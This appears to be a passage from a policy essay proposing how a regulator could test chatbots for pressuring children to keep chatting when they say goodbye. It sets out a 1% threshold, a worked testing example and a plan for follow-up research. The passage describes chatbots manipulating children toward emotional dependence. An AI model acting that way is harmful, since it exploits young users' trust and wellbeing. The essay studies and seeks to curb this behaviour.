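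OpenAI would find it hard to reject such a rule altogether, because its own published rules for users under 18 already forbid ChatGPT from encouraging emotional dependence. The regulator could ask for the tests OpenAI uses to enforce those rules and build on the good ones.

Suppose the panel recommends that chatbots pressure a child to stay in no more than 1% of their replies to goodbyes. An outside tester sends each chatbot 3,000 goodbyes, 1,000 for each age group. One chatbot responds with pressure 12 times, or 0.4%, and passes. Another does so 60 times, or 2%, which would be very unlikely by chance if its true rate were 1%. The regulator orders the second operator to fix its chatbot and publishes both results. The regulator should also check each age group separately, in case most of the failures involve the youngest children.

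Parents and teachers would help with problems the test misses. A teacher could spend one lesson on why a program might say it is lonely, and a parent could report a reply that seems to break the rule. Neither would have to prove that the chatbot caused harm, because the regulator could look for the same behaviour in its own tests.

The test would measure how the chatbot behaves, but not whether children become dependent on it. With families' consent, researchers would follow several hundred children for a year, using their usage records and asking about their friendships and time online. If children who used a chatbot that passed the test withdrew from their friends more than similar children who didn't use one, the legislature would have reason to consider stricter time limits or a minimum age.
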